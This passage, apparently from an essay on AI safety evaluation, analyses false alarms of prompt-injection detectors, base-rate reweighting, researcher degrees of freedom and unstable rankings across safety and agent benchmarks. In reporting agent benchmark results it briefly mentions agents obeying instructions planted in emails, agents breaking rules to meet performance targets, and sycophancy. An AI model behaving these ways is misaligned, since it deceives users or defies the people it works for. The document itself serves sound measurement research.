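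The size of the problem varies between guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words common in prompt injections. False alarms from IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three. For Qwen3Guard they rose from zero to 3.54%, and for Llama Guard 4 from zero to 2.65%. Two guards, including the one the paper introduces, raised no false alarms. The groups of prompts are small, so Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is only four false alarms.

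*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on three kinds of harmless prompts. The first kind was ordinary prompts from the main test set, which was 53% attacks. For the second kind, the researchers searched public collections of conversations and instructions for prompts about security, AI instructions and related topics. They chose these by subject, not because a detector had flagged them. The third kind was written to resemble attacks. The table shows false positive rates for a detector based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and for a simpler one that looks only at which words and word pairs appear.

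| Harmless prompts | DeBERTa detector | Word-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| From public collections, on security-related topics | 31.4% | 46.2% |
| Written to resemble attacks | 48.1% | 33.2% |

The DeBERTa detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the main test, but readers could not tell from that score that it would block almost a third of the security-related prompts from public collections. The detectors also rank differently on the two difficult sets. The word-based detector raises more false alarms than DeBERTa on the public prompts but fewer on the specially written ones.

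Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security language to the DeBERTa detector's training data. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on the specially written set would have concluded that the problem was solved. Raising the threshold did not fix the false positives either, because the detector often gave harmless prompts very high scores. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while keeping the false positive rate on the public prompts at 10% or lower.

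Difficult harmless prompts can still reveal differences between guards that don't show up with ordinary ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores each guard by subtracting the percentage of harmless prompts it blocks from the percentage of harmful prompts it blocks. With ordinary harmless prompts, two text guards scored 87 and 80 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 prompts in each set. With difficult ones, they scored 22 and 71. A company whose users often discuss dangerous subjects would have good reason to prefer the second guard, but the choice would hardly matter for other companies.

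### Reweighting a balanced test

One argument for balanced tests is that they measure detection with far fewer requests. Estimating a TPR of about 90% to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample would need about four million requests to include that many, while a balanced set would need only 800. The evaluator can then calculate precision from the measured TPR and FPR and a realistic base rate. In the example of A and B, this calculation reproduces the realistic results exactly from the balanced ones.

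This requires the evaluator to report the two rates separately. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published defenses and finds a usable false positive rate for only three. For MCP-Guard, one of the other three, the developers reported that the main detector was 96% accurate on a balanced set of 5,258 samples. That accuracy is consistent with any false positive rate from zero to 8%. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the detector could therefore raise anywhere from zero to about 80,000 false alarms per million requests.

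A balanced set also tends to have too few harmless prompts to estimate a low false positive rate precisely. If a classifier flags none of 400 harmless prompts, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.75%, or 7,500 false alarms per million harmless requests. Harmless requests are much easier to collect than attacks, so it makes sense to include many more of them, even if this unbalances the test.

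Adding more prompts to a test does not make it more realistic if they differ from the ones people send. Shire and Kim estimate that the DeBERTa detector's precision falls from 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7% when one in 1,000 is. Both figures assume the low false positive rate measured on ordinary prompts. If all the harmless prompts resembled the security-related ones from public collections, precision would be about 26% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

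The study of hijacked agents found the same effect while holding the base rate at 2%. One detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary, 7.6% with a mixture and 3.9% when they were all difficult. The study concludes that precision depends as much on the kind of harmless cases as on how rare attacks are.

An evaluator can correct for this too, by weighting the FPR for each kind of harmless prompt by that kind's share of real traffic, if the share is known. If 1% of harmless requests were like the security-related public prompts and the rest were ordinary, the DeBERTa detector would flag about 1.5% of harmless traffic. If the share were 10%, it would flag about 4.3%. Prompts written to provoke false alarms may not have a measurable share of real traffic, in which case they have no correct weight. Shire and Kim warn that neither of their difficult sets predicts the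 FPR in use unless the evaluator knows how common security-related language is there.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends estimating the false positive rate from real traffic, or adjusting it to match real traffic, and reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since the true base rate is rarely known. Companies can estimate the false positive rate without checking which flags were correct, because almost all their traffic is harmless. If a classifier flags 0.05% of all requests, its false positive rate can be at most slightly higher than that.

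Here too, public conversations are a rougher guide than production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt earlier design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the rebuilt design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The WildChat rate was roughly the right scale but did not show the nearly twofold difference between the systems. However, the systems guarded different models, whose users may have made different requests.

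## How model rankings change when prompts and scorers are swapped

An evaluator comparing two models must choose the prompts, the number of attempts, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as a failure. Several options are usually reasonable, and each can give a different gap between the models. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. They simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so only 5% should have produced a significant result. That rate rose to 9.5% when the researcher could pick between two outcome measures or average them, and to 12.6% when the researcher ran three conditions and could report any two or all three. Combining these two freedoms with two others raised it to 60.7%.

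Simmons and his co-authors also ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or another song. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040). The researchers reported their data truthfully and used standard statistics, but left out the choices that led to this result.

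Even a researcher who runs only one analysis can have a real chance of a false positive above 5%. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains that this happens when researchers choose the most sensible test after looking at their data, and different data would have led them to another sensible test. For example, an evaluator might see no difference between two models on standard prompts and move on to harder ones, but would have published the first result if it had shown a gap.

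If a safety result changes with the evaluator's choices, that is not evidence that anyone manipulated it. Simmons and colleagues attribute flexible data analysis to ambiguity about the right choice and the wish for a significant result, rather than to dishonesty. Gelman and Loken regret having called the practice "fishing", because the word suggests a deliberate search.

Machine learning researchers have similar freedom in choosing tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Ranking the models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different lists of the top three. Researchers have even more freedom in fields without standard benchmarks, such as recommender systems, where they may unintentionally choose a test that favors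 their model.

### Ten settings and one reported result

Suppose two models are equally safe, and an evaluator compares them at ten levels of difficulty, using separate prompts at each. The chance that at least one level shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the evaluator would report only a difference that favors the newer model, the chance of finding one to report is about 22%. Levels that share prompts or answers give correlated results, which lowers these figures, but they stay above 5% unless every level gives the same result.

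Luck also inflates the gap. If both models fail half the time and each level has 100 prompts, the newer model's largest lead across the ten levels will average about 11 points.

To avoid this, the evaluator can choose a level using pilot data and then test the models once at that level on fresh prompts. If there is no real difference, the fresh test has only a 5% chance of showing one, no matter how the evaluator used the pilot. Fresh prompts also remove the part of the gap that came from luck.

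Fresh prompts do not change the fact that the evaluator picked the difficulty level where the gap is largest. Suppose the two models from the first example, with abilities 1 and 2, are tested at each whole-number difficulty from −3 to 6. The true gap is 1.1 points at either end and 23 points at difficulties 1 and 2, with an average of 9.9. A good pilot will lead the evaluator to difficulty 1 or 2, and the fresh test will confirm a gap of about 23 points. That gap is real and other researchers could reproduce it, but it is more than twice the average. If the models change places as difficulty rises, a pilot can also lead an evaluator to the levels where a preferred model wins, and fresh prompts will confirm that result too.

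### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of prompts and scorer matters for five benchmarks of harmful requests. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, but each has its own prompts and its own scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a rule for turning its verdict into a score. The researchers paired every prompt set with every scorer, for a total of 25 combinations.

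The study tested 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, three were "abliterated" models (altered to stop them from refusing requests), and six were fine-tunes (models trained further, in some cases for finance or medicine). Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers, so any disagreement between scorers on a prompt set came from the scoring alone.

The table shows how the five scorers judged the answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

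| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | a specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | a high degree of compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | about 12% |

A scorer's strictness affects a comparison much as difficulty does. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer judged almost everything unsafe on the other prompt sets too, so it could hardly distinguish between models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their rankings.

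Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The researchers call this difference suggestive (p = 0.05). Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 models, and a split at least that favorable to scorers would happen by chance 29% of the time. These figures also don't show whether the ranking changed, because a strict scorer that halves every model's unsafe rate would add a lot of variation but leave the models in the same order.

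How well the scorers agreed depended on how developers had selected the prompts. Scorers disagreed most on the prompts from HarmEval, whose developers had filtered them with a toxic-language classifier. They agreed most on the prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose developers had chosen requests with specific answers or achievable harmful goals.

The top and bottom of the ranking changed little. Across the 20 remaining combinations, Google's Gemma 2 9B was always among the three safest models, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The middle was much less stable. The three models whose ranks varied most were all fine-tuned for specific fields. The ranks of one finance model spanned nine places, and those of another finance model and a medical model spanned six each.

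Some of this movement is expected, because models in the middle of the ranking often have similar scores and a small change can move them several places. It still limits what a buyer can learn from one benchmark. Any of these combinations of prompts and scorer would identify a model that no longer refuses, but a choice between two fine-tunes could depend on the scorer.

Agreement between benchmarks also varied with the kind of harm. If benchmarks measure privacy violations, for example, one benchmark's privacy ranking of models should correlate more with other benchmarks' privacy rankings than with its own rankings on other harms. For fraud, the average correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, and for political campaigning, 0.37 and 0.76. A claim that one model protects privacy better than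 another therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

Only four of the ten categories passed this check, three of them by less than 0.01. The researchers matched categories by name, so part of the disagreement may come from prompts that ask for different things. Part also comes from how scorers judge harm. When a prompt asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers counted any substantial explanation as harmful, while others required practical steps.

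Tests of social bias disagree in a similar way. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models with three methods, using the same list of nationalities for each. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ (a question-answering test), second when an AI judge rated the answers, and third on a test of how positive its language was. One BBQ question describes a British friend who was rude to guests at an event and asks who is a rude guest. Llama answered that this was unanswerable, which BBQ counts as wrong, although the researchers think caution may be the better response. The AI judge was a larger Llama model, so its ratings may have favored Llama 3.1 8B.

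### Four benchmarks for AI agents

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (May 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and concluded that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory findings about safety. To check this, they ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The table shows how often four of the models behaved unsafely.

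| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the least safe on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. They got 0.10, which is no better than chance.

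Much of this disagreement could reflect real differences in how a model behaves across situations. A model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still obey instructions that an attacker has planted in an email. The results contradict each other only if someone reads each benchmark as a measure of general safety.

That explanation does not cover AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection. InjecAgent gave little information about the ranking, because 10 of the 12 models never failed. Li and colleagues had already chosen the stronger of its two attack settings, after the weaker one gave failure rates near zero for most models. They tuned the difficulty after seeing results, for a sound reason and with full disclosure, but the test was still too easy.

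Three leading models failed every case on AgentDojo but none on InjecAgent, which is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. But in Ma and colleagues' comparison of defenses, a static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense.

One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scale is reversed, since Li and colleagues calculated its rates by subtracting a "security" score from one. This is only a conjecture, but that one scoring step could greatly change the measured agreement between benchmarks. For the 11 models with complete results, the published rates give a W of 0.19 if tied models share a rank. Reversing the AgentDojo ranking would raise W to 0.56, which would suggest that the benchmarks agree fairly well.

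### Fixing choices before the results

Readers can rarely tell how much a published safety score depends on choices such as the prompt and scorer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 34% state which risks they leave out.

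One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their design and analysis before they collect data. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Exceptions include the novice biology trial and OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

Gringras's own preregistered study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that make a model work in several steps. It scored 60,112 answers. The plan listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis and called for repeating the analysis under 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of them, a method known as a specification curve, but Gringras ran one curve with 18 combinations and another with 384.

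The curves showed that one finding was robust and another was fragile. A scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average, and the effect was significant in all 18 combinations. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer significantly lowered scores by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but it significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the 384 combinations. Preregistering a single analysis would have prevented Gringras from picking the more attractive result, but it would not have revealed this conflict.

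The study also had mistakes despite being preregistered. Some registered questions were meant to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they actually tested facts about AI, so Gringras replaced them in an addendum. A preregistered follow-up was meant to use new questions but reused 600 old ones. Readers can judge how much these departures matter because the plans were public and the paper lists the changes.

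Fixing the difficulty in advance risks choosing the wrong level, as happened in the biology trial, where far fewer people finished than its designers had assumed. An evaluator can reduce this risk by registering a rule for setting the level instead of the level itself. For example, the rule could be to use the attack strength at which an older model outside the comparison fails about 40% of the time.

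*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that fixed rules for choosing tasks can preserve agent rankings. Rankings based only on tasks of medium difficulty had a correlation of at least 0.87 with the original rankings on benchmarks that had enough such tasks, and the lowest correlation overall was 0.56. Choosing tasks at random did well on average, but its lowest correlation was −0.19.

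### The cost of showing more results

Reporting every setting takes the least effort. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to report all experimental conditions, including those that failed, which usually takes a few sentences. Readers can then adjust for the number of settings tried. With ten settings, requiring p < 0.005 at each keeps the overall chance of a false positive just below 5%, but keeping the same statistical power takes about 70% more prompts per setting. Outsiders can't easily check whether an evaluator left settings out, and Simmons and colleagues accept that their rules will not stop deliberate deception.

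Plotting results across difficulty levels is more informative than reporting one level, because it shows where the gap between models is largest and whether their ranking changes. Image recognition researchers already plot results against attack strength, and Anthropic has published success rates for several attempt limits. Testing ten levels with 150 prompts each takes 1,500 answers per model. An automated test can easily collect that many, but repeating eight weeks of laboratory work at ten levels would be impractical in a trial with human participants. In such trials, credit for partial progress can provide some of the same information.

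Writing and checking fresh items can be expensive, and the evidence that they are needed is mixed. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies of popular datasets and machine learning competitions that found less harm from reusing test items than theory had led researchers to fear. Fresh data matters more if the evaluator used earlier results to choose the items. The safety items described earlier were chosen this way, and they lost most of their ability to distinguish between models when applied to new ones.

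Strict rules could also slow exploratory work. Gelman and Loken do not want "demands of statistical purity to strait-jacket our science", and say that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. AI safety evaluators face the same problem, because models often fail in ways nobody predicted. An evaluator who notices a strange failure should follow it up, and can report a confirmed harmful answer without having registered a plan to look for it.

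Gringras suspected that scores dropped under the scaffold that splits questions into parts because it often removed the multiple-choice options. Gringras therefore compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. This experiment was not originally planned, but its design was fixed before data collection. Scores changed by about 5 to 20 points on four of five benchmarks. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 with open-ended answers. The two formats also used different scorers, so the differences cannot be attributed to wording alone.

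Gelman and Loken recommend testing claims that come out of exploration in a second study with a preregistered plan. They describe how the psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues found a large, significant link between political attitudes and visual perception. Before publishing, the team repeated the experiment with a new sample, which had a more than 99% chance of confirming the link if it was as strong as the first study suggested. The second study found no significant effect (p = 0.59). Repeating a test on AI models is usually much cheaper than recruiting a new group of people.
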